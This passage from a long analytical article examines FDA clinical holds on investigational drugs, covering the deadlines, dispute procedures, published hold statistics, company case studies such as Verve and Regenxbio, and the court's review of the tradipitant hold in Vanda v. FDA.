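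FDA must reply in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response. It can lift the hold, reduce it to a partial one or continue it, and it must give reasons. It can also raise new deficiencies it finds in the response. If the new dog study shows liver damage at the planned dose, the sponsor has filled the gap, but FDA may now have evidence for the unreasonable-risk ground. The sponsor can sometimes resume the trial without doing the exact study FDA requested, because section 312.42(e) also allows it when the sponsor "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed.

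Congress created the 30-day deadline for FDA's reply in 1997, and FDA added it to the regulation the following year. In connection with the renewal of drug companies' user fees, FDA also promised to answer at least 90 percent of complete responses on time in fiscal years 1999 to 2002. If reviewers expect to miss the deadline, they call the sponsor to explain their progress. Even if the answer is late, the trial stays stopped until FDA tells the sponsor that it may proceed.

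A missed 30-day deadline therefore has opposite effects before and after a hold. If FDA has not responded to a new IND by day 30, the trial can start, so a slow review may expose participants to a drug that reviewers have not finished assessing. Once a hold is in place, volunteers cannot receive the drug until FDA responds, even after day 30, and the burden of a slow review falls on the sponsor.

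This may also affect what reviewers do in the last days of June. The regulation does not extend the 30 days when FDA asks a question, so a toxicologist still waiting for an answer on 30 June has to recommend a hold or let the trial begin without the data. FDA could impose a hold later, but by then volunteers may have taken the drug. A hold for missing information is the surest way to get more time, and some such holds may reflect slow correspondence more than a serious gap. *HHS Operation Trialblazer* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a possible remedy, a proposed pilot in which sponsors would work with outside research institutions and submit parts of a Phase 1 IND as they finish them. Reviewers would have longer to raise a gap if they could read the toxicology before the last part arrived.

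### Disputes, inactive status and termination

A sponsor that disagrees with FDA can ask the agency to reconsider under section 312.48. It takes procedural complaints, such as an unanswered letter, first to the review division and then to an ombudsman. It discusses scientific disputes with the reviewers and can request a meeting with them and their managers. It may bring its own consultants and suggest outside experts, whom FDA can choose to invite. FDA can also refer major scientific questions to one of its standing advisory committees.

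Some commenters in the 1980s wanted sponsors to have a right to advisory committee review. FDA thought this impractical because there could be many disputes and the committees met infrequently. It had also tried a formal appeals process, but dropped it after more than a year because sponsors rarely used it successfully. The replacement process is flexible, but section 312.48 sets no deadline for a decision, and the hold remains in force in the meantime.

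CDER's 1998 procedure included two additional checks on holds. An office director, the division director's superior, reviewed every hold that a division continued after a sponsor's response. A committee also met quarterly to review all new holds on commercial INDs, and sponsors could appear before it. The 2018 procedure contains neither check. Under it, the division director consults the office director before a hold only if the office director's input is needed.

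If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, FDA may move the IND to inactive status. It must first notify the sponsor and allow 30 days for a reply. Commenters asked FDA to do this only when the sponsor had stopped contesting the hold. FDA refused because it wanted to be able to "clear the books", but it accepted that a continuing dispute might be a good reason to keep an IND active. The sponsor of an inactive IND does not have to submit annual reports, but it must notify its investigators and return or dispose of the drug.

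To resume, the sponsor submits a new plan and protocols and waits 30 days, as it would for a new IND. The better reading is that an old hold remains in effect even if FDA does not respond in that time, because section 312.42(e) still forbids the sponsor to resume a held trial without notice from FDA. Read alone, the 30-day provision would let the sponsor resume despite the hold.

FDA may propose to terminate an IND after five years of inactive status. If the trial has been on hold throughout, this happens at least six years after the hold began. The usual termination procedure then applies, and the sponsor has ten days to request a hearing if FDA rejects its explanation. The sponsor therefore has no right to a hearing until FDA moves to end the IND, and by then a long hold may already have ended the project commercially. After termination for inactivity, the sponsor can still propose new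 studies under another IND.

### Why FDA refused advance notice

Commenters on the 1983 proposal objected that FDA's promise to "attempt" discussion could mean anything from a casual telephone call to a formal meeting. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold imposed for safety reasons, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak to the responsible official before a hold took effect. Another accepted that FDA might need to act immediately to protect participants' safety and rights, but argued that any other hold should wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a regulatory hearing.

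In the 1987 preamble, FDA rejected both requests because the process "gives reviewers little time to decide whether proposed studies should begin". FDA had 30 days to review a new trial, and sponsors could significantly change an ongoing trial without notifying the agency in advance. FDA promised a good-faith attempt at discussion, but said its form would depend on how imminent the hazard was and who was available. It accepted some smaller requests, and the final rule requires FDA to explain a hold briefly when it imposes one, specify which studies the hold covers and follow up in writing.

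FDA's reason is convincing when the danger is imminent. If a drug has just put one volunteer in hospital, 48 hours' notice means two more days of dosing for the others.

That reason is weaker when data are missing for a trial that has not started. Nobody is taking the drug, so FDA could give notice on day 28 and impose the hold on day 30 without exposing anyone. Reviewers could raise an obvious gap, such as the short dog study, even sooner. But if they found a problem late, a fixed 48-hour notice period would in effect shorten their 30-day review to 28 days. The reason is stronger for a trial under way. If the sponsor in the example started with 14 days of dosing and then extended it to 28, a volunteer could take the drug past day 14 before a notice period ended. CBER's day-21 target now gives some sponsors more warning than the commenters requested, though it is only a target. If CBER puts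 an active trial on hold by email, it may offer a follow-up call to clarify its reasons, but not for the sponsor to dispute them.

The request to hear appeals before holds took effect had a more serious problem than reviewers' lack of time. If a hold for missing data had to wait for a hearing to end, the trial would start on day 30. Volunteers could finish all 28 days of dosing before FDA ruled on whether 14 days of dog data were enough, so the insufficient-information ground would protect almost nobody in a short trial.

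FDA could have kept the trial stopped and given the sponsor a quick appeal with a fixed deadline. This would not have exposed anyone to the drug or added to the pressure of the first 30 days, although appeals would take up reviewers' time later. The complete response now partly serves this purpose, because a sponsor that believes its data are already adequate can say so in one and receive a written decision within 30 days. However, the decision comes from the same division director who imposed the hold.

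## What is usually missing: the published counts and four cases

FDA does not publish hold letters, and confidentiality rules bar it from discussing the deficiencies in a particular IND. Outsiders learn the reasons for holds from counts that FDA staff have compiled by reading the letters, and from companies that announce holds on their own trials. The counts cover many holds but group them by scientific subject, not legal ground. A company's announcement may give the reason for a single hold, but in the company's own words.

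### How often FDA orders a hold

The most detailed count covers every initial IND that CDER received in fiscal 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). CDER put 125 of the 1,410 INDs (8.9 percent) on hold within the first 30 days. FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* describes the count as a pilot project that responded to worries in the rare disease community that drug development was too slow. CDER put 25 of the 211 INDs for rare diseases (11.8 percent) on hold, compared with 100 of the 1,199 others (8.3 percent). However, 19 of the 25 rare-disease INDs came off hold within a year, compared with 45 of the 100 others.

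Overall, 64 of the 125 INDs came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). The other 61 were still on hold after a year, or their sponsors had withdrawn them.

The project left out holds on trials already under way. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gives CDER's total for 2012 as 198, the lowest in twelve years, so the 2013 total cannot have been smaller. If both counts define a hold in the same way, at least 73 of CDER's holds in 2013, more than a third, came outside the first review of a new IND. By then people may have taken the drug, and some may have been injured. These later holds were probably based on observed harm more often than the 125 were.

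The totals have risen since. CDER ordered 380 holds in fiscal 2022, up 62 percent from 234 in 2018, and 121 of the 380 were partial. CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 to 70 over the same years. On the Pink Sheet figures, then, the growth after 2018 came from CDER, which does not fit well with a popular explanation. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by the Center for Genetics and Society, linked a rise in holds to the industry's move into promising but less-proven technologies such as cell and gene therapy.

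The newspaper's own totals are also higher than the Pink Sheet's. It counted 747 holds in 2022, according to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), a repost of reporting by Medscape Medical News, while the Pink Sheet figures for CDER and CBER add up to about 495. Both publications used data that FDA released under the Freedom of Information Act, so they probably counted different things. A rise in the total is also weak evidence that reviewers have become stricter unless one knows the number of applications. The *Journal* found that holds grew by 66 percent from 2014 to 2021 and applications by 43 percent, so the rate of holds would have risen by about a sixth.

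CBER has published rates as well as totals. It held 26 percent of INDs in fiscal 2021, 22 percent in 2022, 13 percent in 2023 and 8.4 percent by the third quarter of 2024, according to a report in RAPS's *Convergence* (2024) on a talk by CBER official Christopher Joneckis. Joneckis attributed the decline to earlier meetings with sponsors, better outreach, staff training and new internal procedures for ordering holds.

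If he is right, the decline suggests that many of CBER's holds in 2021 concerned gaps that sponsors were able to fix. An early meeting can prompt a sponsor to add a missing report or rewrite a monitoring plan before it files the IND, but it cannot make a toxic product safe. The rates could also have fallen because reviewers became more willing to let trials proceed with the same gaps, or because the mix of products changed.

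### What the letters of fiscal 2013 asked for

FDA staff read the letter for each of the 125 holds and recorded whether the deficiencies concerned clinical matters, product quality or animal toxicology.

| Subject of the deficiency | Holds with this subject alone | All holds citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 34 | 67 |
| Product quality | 35 | 60 |
| Animal toxicology | 17 | 39 |

The remaining 39 holds involved more than one type of deficiency. FDA's staff ranked product quality as the most common reason, but it leads by only one hold among those with a single type of deficiency. When the mixed holds are included, clinical deficiencies are the most common. The published subtotals are also slightly inconsistent. For rare diseases, nine mixed holds should account for at least 18 citations, but the totals allow for only 15. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

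The letters on product quality contain the clearest examples of missing information. In 22 of the 60 cases, the sponsor had not supplied appropriate certificates of analysis, the laboratory documents that record what a batch contains and whether it meets its limits. FDA's staff wrote that this reflected insufficient information to assess the risks to participants, which is nearly the wording of the regulation. Seven INDs lacked most or all of the manufacturing section, and two did not describe the placebo's contents. Other letters cited problems with stability and sterility, or analyses that did not cover the batches intended for the trial. Some cited impurities above acceptable limits, which FDA could identify only because the sponsor had measured them.

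Most of the 39 toxicology holds concerned animal studies that were inadequate for the proposed trial. Some sponsors had not tested the drug in the species that international guidelines call for, and some had not followed good laboratory practice. In about a third of the 39, however, the animals had suffered toxic effects serious enough to prevent human dosing. In a few INDs, every dose had harmed the animals, so there was no NOAEL, or the margin between the animal doses and the human dose was too small.

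In 62 of the 67 clinical holds, the FDA cited no safety signal in humans, as one would expect when most of the drugs were new to the sponsor's own trials. It objected to weak protections in the protocol, such as loose criteria for choosing participants, poor monitoring, or no rule for when to stop dosing a patient who reacted badly. The other five holds concerned a known danger of the drug or its class that the protocol did not address.

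### How many holds concern missing information

These categories correspond only loosely to the legal grounds, so any figure for the insufficient-information ground is an estimate. The narrowest reasonable count includes only the 22 holds with missing certificates, or 18 percent of the 125, and is too low because it omits every missing or inadequate animal study. A broad count includes all 91 holds that involved quality or toxicology, or 73 percent. This is too high because about 13 of them cited toxic effects in animals and an unstated number cited excessive impurities. Excluding the 13 leaves about 78 holds, or about 62 percent.

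About half is a fair estimate, and the published numbers would be equally consistent with 40 or 60 percent.

The larger uncertainty is how to classify the 34 purely clinical holds. If a protocol has no rule for stopping the drug, FDA could say that the IND lacks required information, since the sponsor has to describe how doctors will monitor safety. FDA could also say that dosing people under such a protocol is an unreasonable risk. Counting these holds as missing information gives a share of up to 86 percent.

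There is firmer evidence that in most of the initial holds of fiscal 2013, FDA had not found that the drug was dangerous. It cited toxicity in animals in about 13 of the 125 holds and a known hazard that the protocol did not address in five. Even if none of these overlap, they total about 18, or 14 percent, plus however many holds involved excessive impurities.

FDA's later studies are broadly consistent with this but give less detail. Cancer INDs are the best covered. In *An FDA analysis of clinical hold deficiencies affecting investigational new drug applications*, Manning, Thompson and colleagues (2020) reviewed new commercial INDs for 956 cancer products from 2014 to 2017. FDA put 75 (7.8 percent) on hold, and the total, including those that sponsors withdrew within the 30-day review period, was under 10 percent. Clinical deficiencies were again the most common, followed by product quality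 and then animal and laboratory data. The clinical questions usually concerned safety, eligibility, or the first dose and the plan for raising it.

Manning and colleagues also found that most held INDs were for first-in-human trials or came from sponsors with little regulatory experience. An inexperienced sponsor is more likely to leave something out of the file, but its inexperience is weak evidence that the drug is toxic. Pink Sheet reported that Peter Marks, then the director of CBER, similarly attributed the high number of holds on cell and gene therapies to more trials, inexperienced sponsors and INDs missing key information. He had also named his center's workload as a factor.

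FDA staff do sometimes separate missing data from observed harm. In the webinar *Overview of CDER Nonclinical Resources and Guidance for Approaching First-in-Human (FIH) Studies*, FDA toxicologist Emily Wearne (2024) listed the common nonclinical reasons for holds on cancer drugs. Her list has "Missing studies/supporting information" and "Severe toxicity" as separate items, along with concerns about the starting dose and dose escalation. She did not say how often each occurs. Some of the gaps she warned about are small. For example, FDA can initially accept a draft toxicology report, but it needs a signed report from the pathologist who examined the animals' tissues.

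A larger study of manufacturing deficiencies is harder to use. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, looked at over 1,000 INDs that CDER received between June 2016 and June 2021, and analysed 147 commercial and 211 research INDs on hold. It classified the quality problems, but its abstract does not give the results. Dividing the 358 holds by 1,000 also does not give CDER's hold rate, though the result would be more than a third, four times the share in fiscal 2013. CDER receives roughly 1,500 initial INDs a year, so the sample was only a fraction of the five-year total, and the team may have chosen it partly because it contained many holds.

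Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues (2008), in *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, did similar work on cell and gene therapies, reading the hold letters from the FDA office then responsible for these products. They found that the same deficiencies recurred across INDs and concluded that sponsors could avoid many holds by learning the common deficiencies. This suggests that most of the letters did not concern dangerous products.

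FDA's records on botanical drugs, which come from plants, algae or fungi, can combine the two findings. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 739 botanical INDs from 1984 to 2020. FDA initially held 167 of them, or 23 percent, well above the usual rate. Botanical products are mixtures, and their makers often cannot identify every active component. The paper attributes the initial holds and withdrawals to "insufficient information or concerns regarding the safety of the products", without separating the two grounds. If people have already used a plant safely as a traditional medicine or a supplement, FDA may allow a trial to start without animal toxicity studies.

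### Three holds for missing data

Vertex Pharmaceuticals announced on 2 May 2022 that FDA had stopped its trial of VX-880, a treatment for type 1 diabetes, because there was not enough information to support raising the dose. VX-880 consists of insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells and infused into the liver. Recipients also take drugs that suppress the immune system so that the body does not reject the cells. Vertex planned to give the first two participants half the target dose and later participants the full dose. By then it had treated the first two and one person at the full dose, and it reported that the three had generally tolerated the treatment well.

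Three good results are weak evidence of safety. If the treatment seriously harmed one recipient in five, there would be a 51 percent chance that none of the three was seriously harmed, and an 80 percent chance that the single full-dose recipient was not. FDA could therefore accept everything Vertex reported and still not know whether the full dose was safe.

FDA lifted the hold in early July, about two months later. Vertex's announcements did not itemise the data FDA had wanted or the data the company sent. The trial then continued at the full dose, and its investigators published results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2025. Ten of the 12 participants who had received the full dose in a single infusion no longer needed insulin after a year. Two people in the trial had died, one of fungal meningitis, a known danger for people with suppressed immune systems, and one from the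 worsening of an existing brain condition.

Verve Therapeutics gave a much fuller account of its hold. Its product, VERVE-101, edits a gene in the liver to lower cholesterol permanently after one infusion. Verve was already treating patients in New Zealand and the United Kingdom when FDA held its American IND in November 2022. The next month the company described what FDA wanted:

- more laboratory data on how the treatment's potency differs between human and animal cells
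- more data on the risk of editing sperm or egg cells, and on unintended edits in cells outside the liver
- the available results from the trial abroad
- changes to the American protocol, with stronger contraceptive measures and a longer wait between one participant's dose and the next

The first three items are missing information. The last is a pair of safeguards, which FDA may have requested because it considered the original plan too risky or because it did not know how risky the plan was. One letter can therefore combine both grounds, even when the company describes the hold as a request for data.

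FDA cleared the IND in October 2023, almost a year after the hold. Patients overseas were being treated during that time, and FDA had asked for their results. In April 2024 Verve stopped enrolling patients in the VERVE-101 trial after one of them had a sharp rise in liver enzymes and a fall in platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Verve blamed the fatty particle that carried the editor into the liver, and switched to VERVE-102, which uses a different particle. The problem that ended the VERVE-101 trial was not on the company's published list of what FDA had asked about, so a hold for missing data can delay a product with a real hazard without identifying that hazard.

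In January 2022 Dyne Therapeutics reported a hold on DYNE-251, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. DYNE-251 is a short strand of modified genetic material attached to part of an antibody, which carries it into muscle. The company said FDA wanted more clinical and nonclinical information. No one had yet taken the drug, so the clinical information presumably concerned the trial plan. FDA allowed the trial to start in July 2022. In December 2025 Dyne announced that the drug had raised levels of dystrophin, the protein these patients lack, and said it would seek accelerated approval, a faster route to market based on early signs of benefit.

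Dyne's public explanation was so brief that it would fit a missing toxicology study, a weak monitoring plan or an unexplained finding in monkeys. An outsider can classify the hold as one for missing data only by accepting the company's description.

### A hold after a tumour

In January 2026 FDA placed clinical holds on two gene therapies from Regenxbio, RGX-111 and RGX-121, after doctors found a brain tumour in a child who had received RGX-111 several years earlier. The two products treat related inherited diseases, Hurler syndrome and Hunter syndrome, in which the body cannot break down certain sugars and the brain deteriorates. Both use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into the nervous system. The company said a preliminary analysis had found the virus's genetic material inserted into the tumour's DNA, along with signs that a gene that can drive cancer was overactive. BioWorld's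 *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* noted on 28 January that FDA's deadline for deciding whether to approve RGX-121 was close.

Unlike Dyne, Regenxbio had to explain an injury, which meant studying the tumour, checking the other treated children and estimating how often the same thing might happen. It also could not stop the treatment as it could a daily pill, because a gene therapy remains in the body after one dose. The hold therefore protected only children who had not yet received the therapy.

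Even here, part of the problem was missing information. The tumour appeared after treatment with RGX-111, and FDA also stopped RGX-121 because the products were similar, but it did not know whether RGX-121 carried the same risk. One case is also not enough to establish how common the risk is, or to prove beyond doubt that the treatment caused the tumour.

Further analysis sometimes clears a drug. FDA stopped enrolment in Innate Pharma's trials of the lymphoma drug lacutamab in October 2023, after a patient died of a severe immune reaction. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they gave consent again. According to Awesome Capital, Innate said FDA lifted the hold in January 2024 after the company and the agency determined that the drug had not caused the death. FDA had acted on an observed death, but it still had to resolve whether the drug was the cause.

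### What the public record leaves out

The holds that become public are not a representative sample of all holds. FDA does not have to announce them, and neither do private companies or universities. Publicly traded companies usually disclose them because a hold can matter to shareholders. Of the 125 INDs on hold in fiscal 2013, 65 came from research sponsors, which are typically doctors or academic institutions. Company disclosures to shareholders would therefore probably have revealed fewer than half of the holds.

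The public sample also leans towards observed harm. One review of 39 publicly disclosed oncology holds from 2016 to 2021 attributed 29 to toxicity, seven to manufacturing and three to other reasons. Another, of 33 publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, found that the most common trigger was an injury or death, while about a quarter concerned manufacturing. These lists suggest that FDA mostly stops trials because people get hurt, whereas the fiscal 2013 letters that FDA staff read suggest nearly the opposite. The difference arises partly because the public lists include trials under way, and partly because a death is harder to keep private than a paperwork problem such as a missing certificate.

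Missing paperwork can also be slow to correct. In the oncology review, toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve and manufacturing holds took 108. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only seven manufacturing cases. A real difference is still plausible, because a sponsor can sometimes respond to a toxic effect by lowering the dose in the protocol, but may have to make and test a new batch to show what the product contains.

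Companies also have a financial interest in how they describe a hold. Share prices in the cell and gene therapy sample fell after a hold and generally did not fully recover after FDA lifted it. A request for more data would alarm investors less than a finding of unreasonable risk, so a company may prefer to mention only the request when the letter contains both. Securities law prohibits companies from misleading shareholders, but a company can be vague without saying anything false.

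Two researchers who studied holds on cell and gene therapies named the lack of public information as a major limitation of their work, and suggested surveying companies and examining FDA's review documents (CGTLive, 2024). In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and publish a summary of its reasons within ten days of ordering or lifting one. Patients and doctors could then learn of risks that might affect similar drugs. During the pandemic, Citeline's *Transparency On COVID Vaccine Clinical Holds Needed, Sharfstein Says* reported his call for FDA to explain its holds on COVID-19 vaccine trials and the data behind its decisions to lift them.

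Industry has asked for something more modest. A March 2026 roundtable held by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, with funding from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, recommended that FDA track trends in its IND decisions and improve how it communicates holds. If FDA published those trends, sponsors could see which gaps most often stop a trial. They could not tell whether FDA was ordering more holds for missing data unless the agency also recorded the legal ground for each hold.

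A lawsuit can reveal more about a hold. In November 2019 Regenxbio sued FDA over earlier holds on another of its gene therapies, RGX-314 for eye disease. It claimed that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. Vanda's suit over tradipitant went as far as a public opinion in which a judge examined FDA's reasons.

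## How a court reviewed a hold for missing data

Vanda wanted to give tradipitant to patients for a year. FDA allowed only three months because Vanda had not tested the drug for nine months in dogs or another nonrodent species. Vanda sued in February 2019, and on 31 January 2020 John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, upheld the hold in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*. His opinion is a rare public account of how FDA defended a hold.

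### The year-long trial

Vanda licensed tradipitant from Eli Lilly in 2012 and hoped to use it to treat gastroparesis, a chronic disorder in which the stomach does not empty properly, causing nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. Metoclopramide, the only drug FDA had approved for the disorder, carries a warning against use for longer than 12 weeks. A drug that patients could safely take for years would therefore meet a need, but Vanda needed a long trial to establish long-term safety.

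Vanda filed its IND in September 2016, with toxicity studies of up to six months in rats and three months in dogs. FDA allowed a four-week trial. In April 2018 Vanda proposed to extend it by 12 months. The M3(R2) guideline calls for a nine-month nonrodent study to support a trial of that length, and FDA refused the extension. In May it accepted an eight-week extension, which brought the total to 12 weeks.

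In its complaint, Vanda described months of trying to get FDA to discuss the science. Vanda withdrew its 12-month proposal in May because FDA had threatened a hold that Vanda feared would stop the trial already under way. It then filed a formal dispute, which FDA rejected as premature because Vanda had no protocol longer than three months on file. In September, Vanda submitted the 12-month extension as a separate study so that a hold on it would not stop the first trial. The 30-day review period passed without a hold, but FDA can impose one at any time, and it did so by telephone on 19 December after consulting members of an internal council on medical policy.

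In its letter, FDA gave the deficiency as "Insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects", because Vanda's nonclinical data could not support trials beyond three months. FDA described nine-month nonrodent studies as "required" under M3(R2) and cited one scientific article for the rationale. As a compromise, it offered to let Vanda begin longer human dosing before the nine-month study ended if Vanda added dogs to the study and killed some partway through to look for damage. Vanda declined, saying it accepted animal research in general but not the killing of young beagles in a study it considered scientifically unjustified. The last patient in the trial stopped taking tradipitant on 7 January 2019.

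### FDA's second explanation

Vanda argued in its lawsuit that FDA had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had enforced a nonbinding guideline as if it were law. Just over a week later, FDA asked Judge Bates to send the matter back so the agency could answer Vanda's scientific arguments and clarify the guideline's legal weight. *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (Koblitz, 2019) reports that Vanda supported this request but wanted the judge to lift the hold in the meantime. Bates paused the case for 45 days and left the hold in force.

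FDA reached the same decision, this time with a long explanation. It said the existing dog studies of tradipitant showed signs of toxicity that did not rule out short human trials, but it wanted to know whether those signs would increase with longer dosing. It also compared tradipitant with casopitant, a similar drug. FDA then set out the general evidence that nine months is the scientific minimum for a nonrodent study supporting a long human trial.

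### What the judge was deciding

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, allows a court to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or makes a decision too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion.

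The judge reads the record the agency had and decides whether the evidence permitted the decision, without hearing witnesses or deciding whether the agency was right. Courts defer most when an agency makes a scientific judgment within its own expertise, and Bates placed this case at "the apex" of that deference. Vanda therefore had to show that FDA could not reasonably have found three months of dog data inadequate, not just that the data might be adequate.

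Koblitz, a lawyer who had followed the case, called the outcome "essentially guaranteed" in *Paw Shucks* (2020). A year earlier, she and her colleagues had predicted that FDA would get a remand, that the court would then defer to the agency, and that Vanda would still need a dog study. If Vanda had started a nine-month study when FDA imposed the hold, dosing would have finished in about September 2019, three months before Bates heard oral argument.

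### Late reasons and missing evidence

Courts disregard reasons that an agency's lawyers invent after the decision. Vanda argued that nearly all of FDA's second explanation consisted of such reasons, especially the discussion of toxicity in dogs. Bates replied that an agency may use a remand to expand on a reason it already had, but not to add a new one. The policy council's report and slides from December 2018 both discussed adverse findings in the three-month dog studies, so FDA had this concern before Vanda sued, even if its letter had not explained it clearly.

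Bates also held in the alternative that the second explanation was a new decision, so none of its reasons came too late. This gives FDA considerable latitude, because a sponsor that shows the reasoning in a hold letter was weak may receive the same hold with better reasoning.

Vanda's other procedural objection was that FDA had been selective on remand. The agency had added new studies that supported its position, but not those cited in Vanda's complaint or in a letter from the Humane Society. Bates held that FDA had to consider only the evidence before it, which included the studies in Vanda's original submission. Vanda could have put the newer studies before FDA by formally asking it to lift the hold, or by trying dispute resolution again once the hold was in place. Vanda called a further request "redundant and pointless" because FDA had rejected its arguments so often, but Bates thought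 it self-evident that the request would at least have put the studies in the record.

He also explained that Vanda's submission had to justify the trial by itself. If it left out information that FDA needed to judge the danger, the agency could order a hold without first searching for studies that might fill the gap or hearing a contrary argument. This part of the ruling is the most useful to FDA in later disputes, because a sponsor cannot defeat a hold merely by pointing out that the agency has not proved harm.

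### Whether FDA had enforced guidance as a rule

An agency must invite public comment on rules that bind private parties, but not on general statements of policy, which only indicate how the agency expects to use its discretion. FDA said M3(R2) was a policy statement. Vanda said FDA had treated it as a binding rule, and the hold letter was good evidence for this because FDA described studies in it as "required" under the guideline.

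Bates sided with FDA for three main reasons. In the hold letter, FDA had cited the regulation on insufficient information as its legal authority. In its second explanation, FDA had used the underlying studies to defend the nine-month figure and mentioned the guideline only as part of their history. And M3(R2) is written as recommendations. He reached this conclusion "whatever the merits of such an argument may have been pre-remand", so he did not say whether the original letter would have survived on its own.

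Vanda then argued that the second explanation was itself a new rule, because FDA had in effect replaced "adequate information" with "nine months". Bates answered that FDA had decided only what was adequate for one drug and one proposed trial. Agencies may work out the meaning of a broad standard case by case. At oral argument, Vanda's lawyer pointed out that FDA had called nine-month studies the accepted scientific minimum, a conclusion that would apply equally to other companies. Bates accepted that FDA might well reach the same judgment in similar cases, but he thought agencies would find it difficult or impossible to decide individual cases if every general scientific conclusion required public comment.

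His answer is persuasive as law, but it does little to help a sponsor if FDA never accepts less than a nine-month study. Vanda Pharmaceuticals has since sued for records of cases in which FDA waived the study. In its quarterly report to 30 June 2026, Vanda counted 18 lawsuits for FDA records on this and other subjects, nine of them resolved in its favour and nine still open. Evidence of waivers would support FDA's claim that the guideline is not binding, but the agency might then have to explain why tradipitant did not qualify for one.

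### Whether dog studies predict harm in people

Vanda also argued that FDA had never analysed how well dog studies predict what happens in humans. If they predict nothing, a longer one could not make a human trial safer. Bates replied that Congress and FDA's own regulations treat animal results as relevant to people, since they require sponsors to submit those results before human trials. He acknowledged that FDA had cited no studies for its general statement that animal findings usually apply to humans, but he found the support "implicit in the legal framework and in common sense". He suggested that Vanda direct its objection at the statute and regulations.

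FDA gave a better answer to the narrower question of why rat studies were not enough. Two rat strains had produced dissimilar results, and testing a second species could help show which toxic effects mattered for people. Vanda had also told FDA, in a different IND, that the way dogs' bodies handle tradipitant is consistent with the human data.

The two sides also disagreed about the published research. FDA relied on a paper by Broadhead and colleagues to show that studies in nonrodents often reveal toxicity that rodent studies do not. According to Bates, the longer dog studies in that paper revealed such toxicity in 62.5 percent of cases. In its opening brief, Vanda said the paper had concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted routine testing in dogs, but it later acknowledged that the statement came from an earlier study.

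The 62.5 percent figure is evidence that dogs and rodents differ, but it doesn't measure how often people suffer the harms seen in dogs or how often a nine-month study finds something that a three-month study missed. On duration, FDA cited other work, including a 2006–09 study that found six months too short to assess long-term safety. Bates held that Vanda had offered a different reading of these papers without showing that FDA's was unreasonable, and he did not weigh the papers himself.

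The Humane Society asked to file a brief arguing that dogs are poor predictors of human toxicity, that inbred laboratory dogs may be worse, and that computer models could do better. Bates refused because the studies it cited were not in FDA's record and its other arguments repeated Vanda's. The court therefore did not decide whether dogs predict human toxicity well.

Bates reasoned in part that FDA could not let sponsors start human trials without adequate animal studies. Congress confirmed in 2022 that sponsors can use non-animal methods instead, so a judge today could not rely on a legal mandate for animal testing in the same way. FDA could still ask for evidence about long-term use, and Vanda would have to provide it by another method.

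### How vague "adequate information" may be

Vanda called the hold standardless, and the regulation does ask only for "adequate information" from animal or laboratory studies. Bates read this broad wording as giving FDA discretion. He cited *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court case in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that open-ended words such as "reasonable" and "feasible" give agencies broad choice over policy. A court will rarely overturn a line that an agency draws under such a word unless the line is patently unreasonable and bears no relation to the problem. The nine-month figure therefore only had to be within a "zone of reasonableness", and FDA did not need to prove that nine months was better than eight.

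Sponsors thus have difficulty challenging demands made under a loosely worded rule, because almost any sensible demand will fit it. Vanda's remaining protection was that FDA had to connect its demand to evidence. Bates found that connection in the adverse findings from the three-month dog studies and in the findings from trials of similar drugs.

### Would the hold have survived on missing data alone?

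Those adverse findings make the case an imperfect test of the insufficient-information ground, because FDA was missing data and also had a reason to worry about what the missing study might show. If the dogs had been healthy after three months, FDA would have had only the missing data to rely on.

In a 2005 memo, written seven years before Vanda licensed tradipitant, an FDA official reviewed a study of the drug and reported that "no significant adverse effects" had been observed. The official also wrote that the study could not be considered to have "adequately characterized the toxic potential" of the drug. Vanda cited the first statement as evidence that FDA staff disagreed about the study. Bates quoted both statements and held that disagreement among staff does not invalidate the agency's final decision. He declined to add the memo to the official record because Vanda had not shown that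 FDA relied on it in ordering the hold.

The two statements in the memo are compatible, since an animal study that finds no harm can still leave the risk unknown. Bates did not give the official's reason, but the conclusion was that the information was insufficient, without any sign of harm.

The ruling suggests that a hold based on missing information alone would stand. That was FDA's stated ground in 2018. The agency never found that a year on tradipitant would be unreasonably dangerous, and it let patients take the drug for 12 weeks throughout the dispute. Bates described the relevant factor as the adequacy of the information in the IND. FDA's general argument for nine-month studies did not depend on the toxic signs in the dogs, and Bates accepted the agency's reading of the research behind that argument.

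But Bates relied on those toxic signs when he explained why the hold was reasonable. They also helped FDA on the question of guidance, because a concern about tradipitant in particular is evidence that FDA looked at the drug instead of applying a formula. Without that concern, FDA's reasoning would have been the same for any drug with a three-month dog study, and the claim that it was enforcing an unwritten rule would have been much stronger.

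FDA would probably still have won, because Bates deferred heavily to it on science and the regulation clearly allows a hold for insufficient information. But he did not have to decide that case. His opinion also does not bind other judges, and Vanda did not appeal, so no higher court has examined his reasoning.

### Deference since 2020

After Bates ruled, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts may no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. A sponsor could use this to reopen the question of whether the hold statute covers missing data.

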